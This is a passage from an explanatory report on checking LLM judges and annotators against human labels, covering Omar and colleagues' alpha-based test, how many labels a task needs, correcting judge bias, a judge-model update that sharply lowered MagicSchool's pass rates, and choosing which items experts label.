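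Four examples with human labels raised the average share of experts that GPT-4o mini beat on SummEval from 0% to 77%. On emotional support, examples raised Gemini 1.5 Flash's share from 2% to 61% but lowered GPT-4o's from 55% to 3%. Step-by-step reasoning made results worse in 45% of cases, and panels of LLMs did no better than single LLMs with examples.

The test needs the same people to label every item, which is rare in crowdsourced data. A newer version by Omar and colleagues removes this requirement. It draws three human labels for each item, replaces one with the LLM's, and checks how much Krippendorff's alpha falls. The LLM may increase disagreement by at most 10% over the human level, so if the human alpha is 0.60, the LLM may lower it by at most 0.04.

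When the researchers counted each LLM's best prompting method, which somewhat favors the LLMs, LLMs passed this version in 95 of the 201 combinations. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, passing on 16 of 20 datasets with at least one method. Every LLM again passed on restaurant reviews. None passed on the Loneliness dataset, where alpha was 0.90 among people but fell to 0.61 with the best LLM.

Omar and colleagues could check the verdicts on one dataset of small photos because its answers were known. Eight of the nine combinations of LLM and prompting method that were at least as accurate as people passed, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did. Without known answers, neither version can detect an error that the LLM and the people share.

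### Why a new task needs new labels

These tests have to be redone for each task because the results depend heavily on the dataset. Omar and colleagues found that about 100 items, each with at least three human labels, were often enough. They advise against using their test when the human labelers' alpha is below 0.2, because an LLM that matches those labelers may be matching little more than noise.

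Corrections need new labels for each system as well as each task, since a judge may overrate one system by 12 points and score another accurately. Comparing ten systems with 200 labels each would take 2,000 labels. Giving every system the same inputs helps. In the translation study, using different inputs for the two systems raised the variance of the corrected estimate by an average of 11% to 167%, depending on the dataset.

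A change of judge can also make old labels misleading. At MagicSchool, a supplier's update to one judge model cut the pass rate for factual accuracy from 97% to 11% in a day, although the responses had not become less accurate. The company can test a new judge on its set of severe failures to see whether the judge still catches them, but it needs people to check the judge's flags to find out how many are false alarms.

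A few human labels may be enough to adapt an evaluator. In *Can Programs Replace LLM Judges?* (2026), an LLM writes a small program that grades how relevant texts are to a search topic. With 16 human labels per topic, these programs agreed with official assessors better on every collection tested than two other methods trained on labels did.

Developers can also choose which items experts label. In *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, Lail (2026) separates the part of a judge's uncertainty that more labels can reduce from the part that reflects real disagreement among experts. On one dataset, sending experts the items with the most reducible uncertainty removed 83% more error than sending those with the most total uncertainty. Choosing the items with the fewest labels worked equally well. Items chosen in either way are not a random sample, so developers can't use them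 in the simple correction formula above.
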